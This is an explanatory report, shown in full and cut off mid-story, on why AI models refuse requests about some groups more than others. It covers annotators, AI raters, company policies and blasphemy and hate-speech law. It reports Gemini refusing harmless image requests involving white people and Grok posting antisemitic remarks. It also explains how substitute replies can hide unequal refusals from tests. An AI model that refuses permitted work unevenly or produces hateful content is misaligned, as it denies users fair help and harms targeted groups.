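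Annotators still have to use their own judgment when they are given a definition. Sang and Stanton describe an earlier experiment in which researchers showed annotators Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. The annotators' opinions moved partly towards the definition, but their agreement was only 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

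Annotators still disagree a good deal after thorough training. The 18 research assistants who labelled the Gab posts had studied a manual and trained in person. They gave the same label more than 80% of the time, but agreement was easy because most posts were plainly not hateful. They scored 0.23 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this.

### AI raters

Developers now give some annotation work to AI models. OpenAI, for example, used a copy of GPT-4 to sort replies during GPT-4's training. An AI rater is cheap and applies the same instructions to thousands of replies, but it can also repeat the same mistake across all of them.

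Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human annotators of social media comments. They used a statistical model that separates a rater's strictness from the content of the comment:

log-odds of choosing the more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − rater's threshold − step between the two answers

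A rater with a high threshold chooses the stronger answer only for more hateful comments. The AI raters ranked comments from least to most hateful in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.92. But they had much higher thresholds for labelling a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds.

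The models' ratings also differed from human ratings in ways that depended on the group a comment targeted. These group differences matter more for refusal gaps than the models' general leniency does. A developer can correct an AI rater that is equally lenient about every group by moving one cut-off, but this will not work if its leniency varies by group.

Using several AI raters may not help much, because they tend to make the same errors, whereas the annotators in the majority-vote example judged independently. *StereoTales* (2026) had models and people rate how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were. On a five-point scale, the models' average was only about 0.11 points below the human average, but the difference varied considerably with the trait that the stereotype concerned, such as the person's background. The pattern was similar in models from American, European and Chinese companies,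 so a panel of models from all three groups would probably show it too.

AI raters can also exaggerate a difference that people see. Kim and colleagues had human and AI raters score jokes for social sensitivity on a five-point scale. Humans rated one type of joke 0.58 points more sensitive than another, while the gap was 0.87 for Llama and 1.11 for GPT-4o. The study had only three human raters. If the same thing happened in training, a model could become more cautious than the people it was meant to imitate. The errors do not always favour the same groups. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that an AI judge's agreement with humans varied by target group, but no group did consistently better or worse.

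Telling an AI rater to imagine belonging to a group is a poor substitute for asking members of that group. Giorgi and colleagues gave Solar, a small open model, each human annotator's characteristics and had it label the same posts. Its labels differed significantly in only 3% of the pairings, compared with 46% for the humans. Where both showed a difference, the strength and direction of the model's bias were almost unrelated to those of the humans' bias. Newer models may imitate people better, but a developer would need to check this against real annotators.

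### Whose judgment should count

Since annotators disagree, a developer has to decide whose view a model should learn. The three main candidates are members of the target group, a representative sample of the public, and trained raters who apply a written rule.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue for paying special attention to the group a text targets. Its members are the people a harmful text would hurt, and they are likely to know from experience what an insult means and what tends to follow from it. An ordinary majority vote can leave them out or outvote them. If 2% of annotators are Muslim, about 90% of randomly chosen panels of five will include no Muslims, and almost none will have a Muslim majority.

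Judging by the ratings in *ModelCitizens*, a model that followed the judgments of a group's own members would allow more content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but less about Asian people.

One objection is that groups do not have a single view. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of a group now use among themselves with pride or affection. They asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities to label 100 posts for each of three slurs. When the annotators assumed that a post's author belonged to the group, their agreement on whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech was between 0.17 and 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For posts containing the n-word, agreement was slightly below chance when they assumed that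 the author was an outsider.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that upbringing and personal history accounted for some of the disagreement. The sample was small, and people may agree more about ordinary jokes, because slurs in posts without context are unusually hard to judge. But the results show that a developer cannot hire a few members of a group and treat their answers as the group's opinion.

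Believers may object to criticism of their doctrine as well as to attacks on themselves. Former believers, whom such criticism may help, no longer count as members of the group. If a developer always defers to believers, the religion whose members take offence most readily will get the most protection for its beliefs. The developer would be applying the same rule to every group, but people who want to criticise that religion would be refused more often.

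A representative sample of the public gives no group a veto, and it suits a chatbot that serves the whole public. Fleisig and colleagues discuss a related system in which an evaluator chooses a "jury" of annotators with particular characteristics, and the system predicts the jury's verdict. A developer could choose a jury that matches the national population, or one with extra seats for the group concerned. Fleisig and colleagues object that the evaluator may not recognise which group a text targets, or may choose jurors likely to agree with him. A sample of the public would also include the public's prejudices, and someone would have to decide which country's public to sample.

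The case for trained raters is that they can apply the same standard to every group, and that users can read and challenge that standard. Untrained annotators may instead be reacting to how much they respect the target. But whoever writes the standard makes the hardest decisions, and raters with the same manual can still read the same post differently, as the Gab research assistants did.

A developer can model annotators' views individually instead of reducing them to one label. Fleisig and colleagues built a program that predicts how individual annotators would rate a text from their demographics and their answers to a short survey. Compared with a version that used only the text, it reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 22% and the error in predicting how much annotators would disagree by 33%. A moderation service could use such predictions to send disputed posts to a person.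 A chatbot has to answer at once, but when predicted disagreement is high, it could write a milder joke instead of refusing. Its developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's predicted ratings.

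## How company policies produce differences

Developers' main published policies rarely create a refusal gap directly by telling the model to protect some groups more than others. A gap is more likely to arise because a policy leaves a word like "insult" undefined, or because training teaches the model something the policy's writers did not intend.

### How a written rule reaches the model

A company can use its policy to train a model. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have, to produce artificial training examples and to rank Claude's responses. Claude can learn much of such a text. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new constitution* that the document was not in the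 model's system instructions and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used it in training.

A policy can also serve as a grading standard. OpenAI intended the first Model Spec partly as guidance for the people who rate model replies (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). In March 2026, it released tests that check its models against the Spec. A rule used this way affects the model only through graders' readings of it, which can differ.

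Finally, a company can put a rule in the system instructions. This is the fastest way to change a model's behaviour, because it needs no retraining and the company can reverse it within hours. The rule affects only the product whose instructions include it.

None of these methods guarantees that a model will follow its developer's rules. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models with their developers' published rules and found that compliance differed by up to 20% between companies.

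### What the policies say about groups

The table compares the main texts from four companies. The Google entry refers to its guidelines for the Gemini app, and the xAI entry refers to the system instructions for Grok that xAI began publishing in May 2025. The OpenAI entry comes from the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*. The Anthropic entries come from its *Usage Policy* and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

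| Text | Main rule on hateful content | Neutral between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No slurs, insults or demeaning language about protected groups | Yes, but with a request for respect towards less mainstream traditions |
| Anthropic's usage policy | No promotion of hateful behaviour, or of discrimination based on protected attributes | Yes |
| Anthropic's constitution | Mostly leaves the decision to Claude's judgment | Partly: both equality and the safety of vulnerable groups count |
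| Google's Gemini guidelines | No incitement, dehumanising statements or calls for discrimination | Yes |
| xAI's instructions for Grok | In mid-2025, encouraged politically incorrect claims if well supported | Yes, they singled out no group |

OpenAI's examples make its neutrality unusually clear. The model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians into camps, and should leave "no white people" out of a roommate ad. It may write "no parents", because parents are not a protected group. Developers and users cannot switch off the rule against hateful content, even for a comedy app built on OpenAI's models.

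The Spec is less clear about jokes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding professor asks for a roast and gets one, under a heading about characteristics that are not protected. Religion is protected, and the examples under the rule on hateful content do not include a mild joke about believers. A model could reasonably treat such a joke as an insult or as harmless fun.

The Spec gives firmer support to criticism of doctrine. Under the Spec, models should not avoid a topic just because it is sensitive, and should generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when asked. But they should also present "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions" with context and respect. This clause comes closest to favouring some religions over others, and the Spec does not define "mainstream". Islam has well over a billion followers but is a small minority religion in the United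 States, so a model could decide either way on whether the clause covers it. The clause concerns how a model describes a tradition, and users can override it, so it should affect how warmly a model writes about a religion more than whether it refuses.

A separate fairness rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires the same standards in similar situations. For example, identical proofs submitted by Mike and Maria should get the same score. Applied to jokes, the rule would require a model to treat matched prompts alike unless the difference between the groups was relevant. However, the December 2025 version tells models to do nothing when two rules of the highest rank conflict, and both the fairness rule and the rule against hateful content had that rank in October. If a model has already joked about group B but classifies the same joke about group A as possibly hateful, it may therefore refuse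 the second request, and the two groups would still be treated differently.

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation. They accept that this makes Claude less predictable and harder to evaluate. They ask Claude to weigh many values, including fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups, but give no formula for trading one against the other. Claude could therefore use the constitution to justify either treating two groups identically or being more cautious about a group that faces frequent attacks.

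Askell and colleagues also give a reason to avoid narrow rules. They warn that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, may come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people. Similarly, a model taught to decline jokes about one religion, without being told why, might start to evade other requests involving that religion, including neutral questions its developer wanted it to answer.

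Anthropic's usage policy governs what customers may do with Claude, not exactly what Claude should write. Its description of protected attributes has become more definite. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* reports that in January 2024 the policy protected people on the basis of race, religion and several other attributes, or "any other identifying trait". Read literally, that phrase covers lawyers and supporters of a football club. The current version drops it and names eight attributes, including religion and caste, but introduces them with "including", so others may also be covered.

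Companies also write rules to protect themselves. OpenAI lists avoiding legal and reputational harm among its goals, and Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic's more specific guidelines can reflect legal constraints, commercial viability and reputation. A company that expects more trouble from customers or governments over jokes about one group therefore has a reason to be stricter about those jokes, even if its public policy is neutral.

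### What an outside review found

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reviewed the terms and usage policies of eight AI companies in May and June 2025. They checked whether each company's hate speech rules stated whom they protect, which kinds of speech they restrict and why, and whether anyone, such as journalists, is exempt.

Only the French company Mistral clearly listed the protected groups. Its usage policy named race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. Its terms of service had a different list ending in "etc.", but the reviewers decided that the usage policy was clear enough. They also credited Anthropic, Meta and Mistral with giving some detail about the kinds of speech they restrict. No company adequately explained its reasons or its exemptions.

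xAI had no hate speech policy at all. Its terms instead warned users that Grok might produce coarse language or crude humour. This helped xAI to the top of the review's overall ranking, with 65% of the available points, compared with 60% for OpenAI, 59% for Anthropic and 22% for Alibaba, which came last. The ranking rewards support for free expression, not equal treatment. A company could score well by letting its model insult everyone, or by letting it insult only some groups.

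In their review, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for naming protected groups, although its Model Spec names several. This is mainly because they were assessing rules for users, and the Spec contains rules for models. The Spec's list also ends in "etc.", so it probably wouldn't have earned credit anyway.

Naming the protected groups does not ensure equal treatment. Mistral's moderation service gave near-maximum hate scores even to favourable sentences about white nationalists, a group that its policy does not list. Grok, with no policy, had some of the smallest gaps in the joke tests, partly because a model that refuses very little cannot have a large refusal gap.

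### How a model fills the gaps in a rule

Suppose that a company's rule clearly settles 80% of the requests that mention a group, and that the model applies it equally to groups A and B. The rule does not settle the other 20%, which are mostly jokes and mild stereotypes. There the model relies on associations from its training data, and refuses 70% of requests about A and 30% of those about B. The overall refusal gap is

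share of requests left open × gap among those requests = 0.2 × 40 points = 8 points

A test that used only jokes would show a 40-point gap. The company could truthfully say that its policy is neutral and that its model follows every clear part of it.

OpenAI makes a related argument for detailed rules. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, OpenAI argues, people would have no way to debate what it should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. Making the model more intelligent would not solve this, because deciding whether a joke is too cruel requires a value judgment as well as knowledge.

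A more detailed rule leaves less open to interpretation only if the detail covers the doubtful cases. A list of protected groups establishes that Muslims and Christians both count, but not whether a joke about fasting or confession is demeaning. Examples of a permitted joke and a forbidden joke for each of several religions would probably help more.

An extreme example is Grok in July 2025. xAI had added a system instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok's account on the social network X was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the instruction and later blamed a code change that had restored older instructions, including ones to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. These had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

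None of the instructions mentioned Jews. If xAI's account is right, Grok targeted them because of the posts it was imitating and what it had learned in training. A neutrally worded instruction to be bold can therefore produce very unequal results, just as an instruction to be careful can.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added a tool to Gemini that made pictures from written descriptions. Users soon found that the tool added racial diversity where it made no sense, such as by showing Nazi-era German soldiers as Black or Asian. Some also reported that it refused to make pictures of white people, such as a white couple or family, but made the equivalent pictures of Black people. Google suspended the tool's ability to make pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launch.

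Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that two things had gone wrong. First, Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because users worldwide might ask for something general such as a picture of football players, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

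Only the second fault was over-refusal, since the first affected what the pictures showed. Raghavan said that Gemini should have followed requests for a specific kind of person, such as a Black teacher or a white veterinarian. By Google's account, then, the policy was meant to be neutral, and the refusals violated it.

This explanation is incomplete, because general caution about race would have made Gemini refuse requests for Black couples as well as white ones. If the users' reports were typical, something else must have made the word "white" more likely to trigger a refusal. The model may have learned to associate requests for only white people with racist content, or it may have treated them as attempts to undo the diversity that Google had asked for, which requests for Black couples did not seem to threaten. Google did not publish enough about the training to show which explanation,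 if either, was right. The evidence of a gap consisted mostly of screenshots, and Google withdrew the tool before anyone could run a large matched test.

The case still shows how a policy that doesn't mention refusals can cause a gap between groups. Google wanted to correct a known fault in image generators, which tend to show mostly white people when the request doesn't specify race. It seems to have tested the correction too little on requests that did specify race. In August 2024 it began letting users generate pictures of people again, using a newer image model.

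### Meta's internal standards

Companies' published policies may leave out important details. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec does not include every internal policy distinction, and outsiders seldom see such distinctions. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

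Meta's rules for its chatbots prohibited hate speech in general but made an exception for statements demeaning people because of their protected characteristics. One example of an acceptable reply was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The reply became unacceptable if it also compared Black people to animals. Most of the public anger concerned a different passage, which allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and which Meta removed after Reuters asked about it.

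The boundary therefore depended on the kind of insult, not on the group. A rater applying it consistently would also accept a paragraph arguing that white people or Christians are less intelligent. The rule could be neutral and still be bad, since allowing users to demean all groups equally does not make the result harmless. It would also affect groups unequally in practice if users requested such paragraphs about some groups much more than others.

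Reuters reported that the standards described replies Meta would tolerate, not necessarily ideal ones. The standards are not evidence of how often Meta's chatbots gave such replies. Meta's models may well have refused many requests that the standards allowed, which would count as over-refusal under Meta's own rules even though most people would approve of it.

### Answering within limits

OpenAI introduced a method called *safe completions* with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under its earlier method, a model learned to judge the request and then either answer fully or refuse. Under the new one, it learns to give the most helpful reply that stays within the rules. During training, the score for each reply is roughly

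reward = helpfulness × safety

with both measured from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply scores close to zero however helpful it is. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can score well.

This could reduce gaps that come from treating a group's name as a warning sign, because the score depends on the reply and not just on the words in the request. But the method still relies on someone, or some program, to judge safety. Suppose that a gentle joke scores 0.8 for helpfulness, while a substitute joke about weddings in general scores 0.5 and is perfectly safe. These invented scores show what happens if the grader is more nervous about group A:

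| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Joke about B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Substitute joke | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The model learns to write the joke when asked for one about group B, but to offer a substitute, rather than refuse bluntly, when asked for one about group A.

The Model Spec's sample replies follow this pattern. When a user wants to taunt a gay classmate, the model offers playful jokes that put nobody down. When a user wants Christians sent to camps, it offers to discuss religion's role in public life or religious persecution. These are sensible replies to hostile requests. But when a request is milder, offering a substitute may hide unequal treatment from users and from tests that count only plain refusals.

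Other companies have also tried to reduce refusals. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4 answered ambiguous requests with general information more often than its predecessor did. Meta said that Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. These averages do not show whether refusals fell equally for every group.

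### The companies' own tests for even-handedness

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias. OpenAI's, released in October, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. OpenAI checked the answers for five faults, including refusing to discuss a political question without good reason. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any sign of political bias. That last figure includes the many conversations unrelated to politics, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles a contentious request.

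Anthropic's test, released in November, is closer to the matched-prompt method. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, including essays and humour. In a typical pair, one request asks for a case for the Democratic position on an issue and the other for the Republican position. An AI grader then judges whether the model helped both sides equally well. These were the results:

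| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences between the top four are too small to matter much, especially because Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main grader. Anthropic also checked the results with other graders, including GPT-5.

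Both tests compare political positions, mostly American ones, so neither can settle complaints about religion. A model that argues equally well for Democrats and Republicans may still joke about Christians and refuse to joke about Muslims. Anthropic also reported refusals as an average, which was 5% for Claude Opus 4.1. That could mean the model refused 5% of requests from each side, or 10% from one side and none from the other.

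The method would work well for religion. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a tester could replace the two political parties with two religions and keep the same range of tasks. The tester would have to choose new topics, since few political issues have an equivalent in every faith.

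## Which groups the law protects: blasphemy and group defamation compared

Legislatures and courts have had to decide whether an insult to a religion counts as an insult to its followers, a question that AI companies' policies often leave open. Blasphemy laws, which protect the religion, and group defamation laws, which protect the followers, can both treat groups unequally. Some name a single religion. Others cover every religion but punish speech only if it hurts feelings or threatens the peace, so they can give more protection to groups that react more strongly.

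### Laws that favour one religion

England's common law of blasphemy protected Christianity, mainly the Church of England. In 1838 a judge told a jury that people were free to attack Judaism, Islam or even other Christian denominations.

Abdul Hussain Choudhury challenged this limit after the publication of Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, which many Muslims considered an insult to Muhammad. He asked a magistrate to summon Rushdie and his publisher for blasphemy, and the magistrate refused. In *Choudhury*, reported in 1991, the High Court agreed that the offence covered only Christianity. The judges held that only Parliament could extend it, and said they would not have extended it even if they could, partly because it would be hard to decide which religions it should cover.

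Parliament abolished the offence of blasphemy in England and Wales in 2008. This made the law treat religions equally by removing Christianity's protection rather than extending it to other faiths.

Pakistan did the opposite. It inherited a British colonial provision, section 295-A of its penal code, which covers the religious beliefs of any class of citizens. In the 1980s it added sections that protect Islam alone. The website Persecution of Ahmadis (2021) reproduces the wording of the main provisions, and the European Union's asylum agency sets out the penalties in EUAA's *Blasphemy law*:

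| Section | What it protects | State of mind in the text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295-A | Religious feelings of any class of citizens | Deliberate and malicious | 10 years in prison |
| 295-B | The Quran | Wilful | Life in prison |
| 295-C | The name of Muhammad | None stated | Death |

The sections differ in both their penalties and how easily someone can break them. A prosecutor must show malice under 295-A, but even an indirect "imputation, innuendo, or insinuation" is enough under 295-C. The *Criminal Law (Amendment) Act 1986*, which created 295-C, allowed life imprisonment as an alternative to death, but Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court ruled in 1990 that only death was consistent with Islam. The court also wanted the section to cover insults to other prophets, but parliament never made that change.

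Section 298-C of Pakistan's penal code punishes Ahmadis for calling their faith Islam or for preaching it. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but the country's constitution classes them as non-Muslims. A law that protects one group's beliefs can therefore make it a crime for another group to express its own.

Pakistan has not executed anyone for blasphemy, according to the EUAA, but hundreds of people are in prison on such charges. In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of Qaiser Ayub, a Christian convicted of defiling Muhammad's name (IANS, *Lawyers condemn Pakistan SC's 'devastating' decision to uphold Christian man's death sentence*, 2026). The following month it set aside the death sentences of two siblings after 20 years, finding that evidence of mental illness raised doubts about their culpability (Iqbal, *Siblings acquitted in blasphemy case after 20 years*,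 2026).

### Laws that cover any religion

India inherited the same colonial provision as Pakistan but did not add sections protecting one religion. The provision resulted from a case in the 1920s, in which prosecutors charged a Lahore publisher with promoting hatred between classes of people for issuing a pamphlet that mocked Muhammad's private life. The Lahore High Court acquitted him in 1927, ruling that an attack on a dead religious leader was not an attack on Muslims as a class. That year, the colonial government responded by making it a crime to insult the religion of a class.

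India's current version, section 299 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, replaced the old section 295A in July 2024. Anyone who insults the religion of "any class of citizens" with the deliberate and malicious intention of outraging their religious feelings can be imprisoned for up to three years (lawx.in, *Section 299 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*). India's Supreme Court upheld the old section in 1957, reasoning that it covered only aggravated insults, not careless ones.

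Courts apply the section to Hindu texts as well as Islamic ones. According to ApniLaw's *Section 299 BNS criminalizes deliberate acts intended to insult religious beliefs*, the Allahabad High Court held that Priyanka Bharti, a party spokeswoman, had on the face of it committed an offence when she tore pages from the Manusmriti during a live television debate. The Manusmriti is an ancient Hindu text that many Indians condemn for its treatment of lower castes.

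The section treats all religions alike, but it doesn't protect atheists, because they have no religion to insult. It also depends on how offended believers are. If one community is outraged by a cartoon of its founder and another ignores a similar cartoon, prosecutors will have more reason to charge the first cartoonist.

Denmark's recent law protects objects instead of feelings. When the Danish parliament abolished its old blasphemy offence in 2017, it said the law should shield people from scorn but should have no special rules protecting religions and gods from criticism. A series of Quran burnings followed in the summer of 2023. According to the Library of Congress's *Denmark* (2023), the government argued that the burnings had worsened the terrorist threat and made Denmark look like a country that encouraged mockery of other religions.

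In December 2023 Denmark's parliament voted by 94 to 77 to ban "inappropriate treatment" of a text with significant religious importance for a recognised religious community, or of an object that looks like such a text. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Under official guidance, burning, kicking, tearing or stabbing a holy book would count, as would wrapping it in bacon, but wrapping it in a pride flag would not. Cartoons of Muhammad remain legal.

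The law covers only some religions, though it does not name Islam. The first draft covered religious communities whether or not they were registered. According to Via Ritzau's *The Danish Government introduces legislation to take action against systematic denigration*, the revised bill covered only Denmark's Lutheran church and communities registered as recognised. A small unregistered religion therefore gets no protection, and a religion without scriptures has nothing for the law to protect.

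Danish prosecutors have so far used the law against people accused of mistreating the Quran. The first conviction came in May 2025, when a court fined Rasmus Paludan, founder of the far-right party Stram Kurs, 10,000 kroner, according to B.T.'s *Rasmus Paludan kræves igen dømt for at overtræde koranlov* (2026). His appeal was due before a higher court on 3 December 2026. He also faces trial in January over five incidents outside the Indonesian, Turkish and Pakistani embassies. He denies those charges and argues that the books he burned were not Qurans and did not look like them.

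Germany has a broader law. Section 166 of its criminal code sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for publicly defaming the religion or worldview of others in a way likely to disturb the public peace. A worldview can be non-religious, so humanists get the same formal protection as Catholics. Courts have used the section to protect different faiths. In 2006 a court in Lüdinghausen convicted a man who had distributed toilet paper stamped with the word "Koran". Ten years later the same court convicted a retired teacher over anti-Christian slogans on his car.

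The public peace condition can still make section 166 unequal in practice. If people are likely to riot over an insult to one religion but ignore the same insult to another, only the first clearly meets the condition. Critics object that the section rewards the threat of violence.

### How many countries have blasphemy laws

Counts of blasphemy laws differ because organisations define them differently. Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) found them in at least 89 countries, home to 57% of the world's population. That total includes laws against hurting religious feelings, such as India's. The United States Commission on International Religious Freedom counted 95 countries, 16 of them in Europe, according to Baptist Standard's *Commission identifies 95 countries with blasphemy laws*. Five of the 95 can impose the death penalty: Iran,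 Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Mauritania and Brunei.

Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* found such laws in 79 of 198 countries and territories. The difference between 79 and the totals of 89 or 95 does not show that blasphemy laws are spreading. None of the totals separates countries that protect one religion from those that protect all religions, a distinction that matters more for equal treatment.

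### Laws against degrading a group

The United States Supreme Court distinguished between attacks on a faith and attacks on its followers in two cases decided within a month of each other. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois*, decided in April 1952, it voted five to four to uphold the conviction of Joseph Beauharnais, a white supremacist who had distributed leaflets accusing Black people of rape, robbery and other crimes. He was convicted under an Illinois law that banned publications portraying "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in a class of citizens of any race or religion. The court reasoned that if a state could punish libel of one person, it could also punish libel of a group.

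In May the court unanimously struck down New York's ban on *The Miracle*, an Italian film that officials had found sacrilegious. It held in *Burstyn v. Wilson* that it was not the government's business to suppress attacks on a religious doctrine. So for a time, an American state could punish people for defaming Catholics as a group, even though it could not punish them for mocking Catholic beliefs.

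The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Beauharnais*, but its later free speech decisions leave little room for such laws. The most relevant is *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). Several teenagers burned a cross in a Black family's yard, and the city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender". All nine justices found the ordinance unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why.

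Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, objected to the ordinance's list of protected characteristics. A speaker could use the same fighting words about someone's political party, union membership or homosexuality without breaking the ordinance. Scalia also thought the ordinance favoured one side of an argument, because people could hurl abuse at religious bigots but could not answer with abuse based on religion. Most anti-discrimination laws list protected characteristics to secure equality, but the majority in *R.A.V.* saw the list as treating speakers unequally. After the ruling, states could still punish cross-burning that involved threats, trespass or arson.

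Canada protects people on listed grounds but sets a high threshold for restricting speech. In *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013), its Supreme Court considered a provincial ban on material that exposes people to hatred or "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity" of people on listed grounds, including religion. William Whatcott had distributed four flyers attacking homosexuality. The court struck out the words about ridicule and dignity because they would restrict merely offensive speech, but kept the ban on hatred. It defined hatred as extreme feelings of detestation and vilification, judged by how a reasonable person would see the material. Two of the four flyers broke the narrower rule.

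Whatcott argued that he was attacking conduct, not people. The court answered that some conduct is so central to a group's identity that an attack on it can amount to an attack on the group. The same reasoning could apply to religion, since someone who calls prayer or fasting a sickness may be attacking the people who pray and fast. If courts applied this reasoning too readily, they would treat much criticism of doctrine as hatred of believers, though the high threshold for hatred reduces that risk.

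Section 130 of Germany's criminal code protects national, racial, religious and ethnic groups and other "sections of the population". It punishes speech that incites hatred against them, or that insults or maligns them in a way that violates their human dignity, if the speech is likely to disturb the public peace. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. Arguing that Christianity or Islam is false does not break this law, but calling Christians or Muslims vermin may.

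### Holocaust denial

Germany, Austria, France and several other countries also punish Holocaust denial. Defenders of these laws, which look like bans on a claim about history, treat them as laws against degrading people. Germany's Constitutional Court took this view in 1994, when it accepted that denying the persecution of the Jews insults Jews living today.

Section 130 covers denial of crimes committed under Nazi rule, so it also protects other victims, such as Roma. Denying Nazi genocide carries up to five years in prison if the denial is likely to disturb the public peace. Since 2022 the section has covered denial of other genocides too, but only if the denial is also likely to incite hatred or violence, and the maximum sentence is three years.

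The European Court of Human Rights has also treated genocides differently. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), it ruled by ten votes to seven that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's free speech by convicting him for denying the Armenian genocide, although it had accepted convictions for Holocaust denial in earlier cases. The judges based the distinction on the history of the countries that had punished Holocaust denial and on the close link between Holocaust denial and antisemitism. They found no comparable link between the politician's statements and hatred of Armenians in Switzerland. Armenians could reasonably reply that the court had given their history less protection. The court's reasoning depends on facts about each country, so the result could differ where denial of the Armenian genocide regularly accompanied attacks on Armenians.

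### Why British law protects Jews and Sikhs more than Muslims

British race law protected some religious communities long before Parliament passed a law on religious hatred. In *Mandla v. Dowell Lee* (1983), a private school had refused to admit a Sikh boy unless he cut his hair and stopped wearing a turban. The Race Relations Act 1976 banned discrimination based on ethnic origin but not religion, so the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether Sikhs were an ethnic group.

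Lord Fraser identified two essential features of an ethnic group: a long shared history that the group sees as setting it apart, and a cultural tradition of its own. Common ancestry, language, literature or religion could also help show that a group was ethnic. Sikhs met the test, and courts accepted that Jews did too. Tribunals later decided that Muslims did not, because they come from many nations and share mainly a faith. Christians did not qualify either.

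Incitement to racial hatred was already a crime, and its definition of race included ethnic origin. It therefore protected Jews and Sikhs, but not Muslims, Christians or Hindus as such. The Racial and Religious Hatred Act 2006 partly filled this gap in England and Wales. The government had wanted a broader offence, but the House of Lords narrowed it and the House of Commons accepted the change. The two offences differ as follows:

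| | Racial hatred | Religious hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Groups protected | Groups defined by race, nationality or ethnic origin, including Jews and Sikhs | Groups defined by religious belief or lack of it |
| Words covered | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Threatening only |
| Effect on others | Intended or likely to stir up hatred | Intended to stir up hatred |
| Special protection for free speech | None | Wide |

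The free speech clause protects "ridicule, insult or abuse" of religions and of their followers' beliefs and practices. It also protects attempts to convert people, but not threats against believers intended to stir up hatred.

Publishing an insulting leaflet about Jews as a people may be a crime if the leaflet is likely to stir up hatred, even if it contains no threat and the author did not intend that result. Publishing a similar leaflet about Muslims is not the offence of stirring up religious hatred, though prosecutors could still use the racial offence if it attacked, say, Pakistanis under the name of Muslims. The law therefore affects the two groups unequally, but the difference came from the history of race law and from Parliament's wish to protect criticism of religion, not from a decision that hatred of Muslims matters less.

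### A Quran burning in London

A recent English case tested whether a public order offence could be used in place of the abolished blasphemy law. On 13 February 2025, Hamit Coskun, an atheist who grew up in Turkey, burned a Quran outside the Turkish consulate in London while shouting insults about Islam. A man came out of a nearby building, threatened to kill him and returned with a knife. He chased Coskun, slashed at him and kicked him after he fell. A passing delivery cyclist then kicked Coskun.

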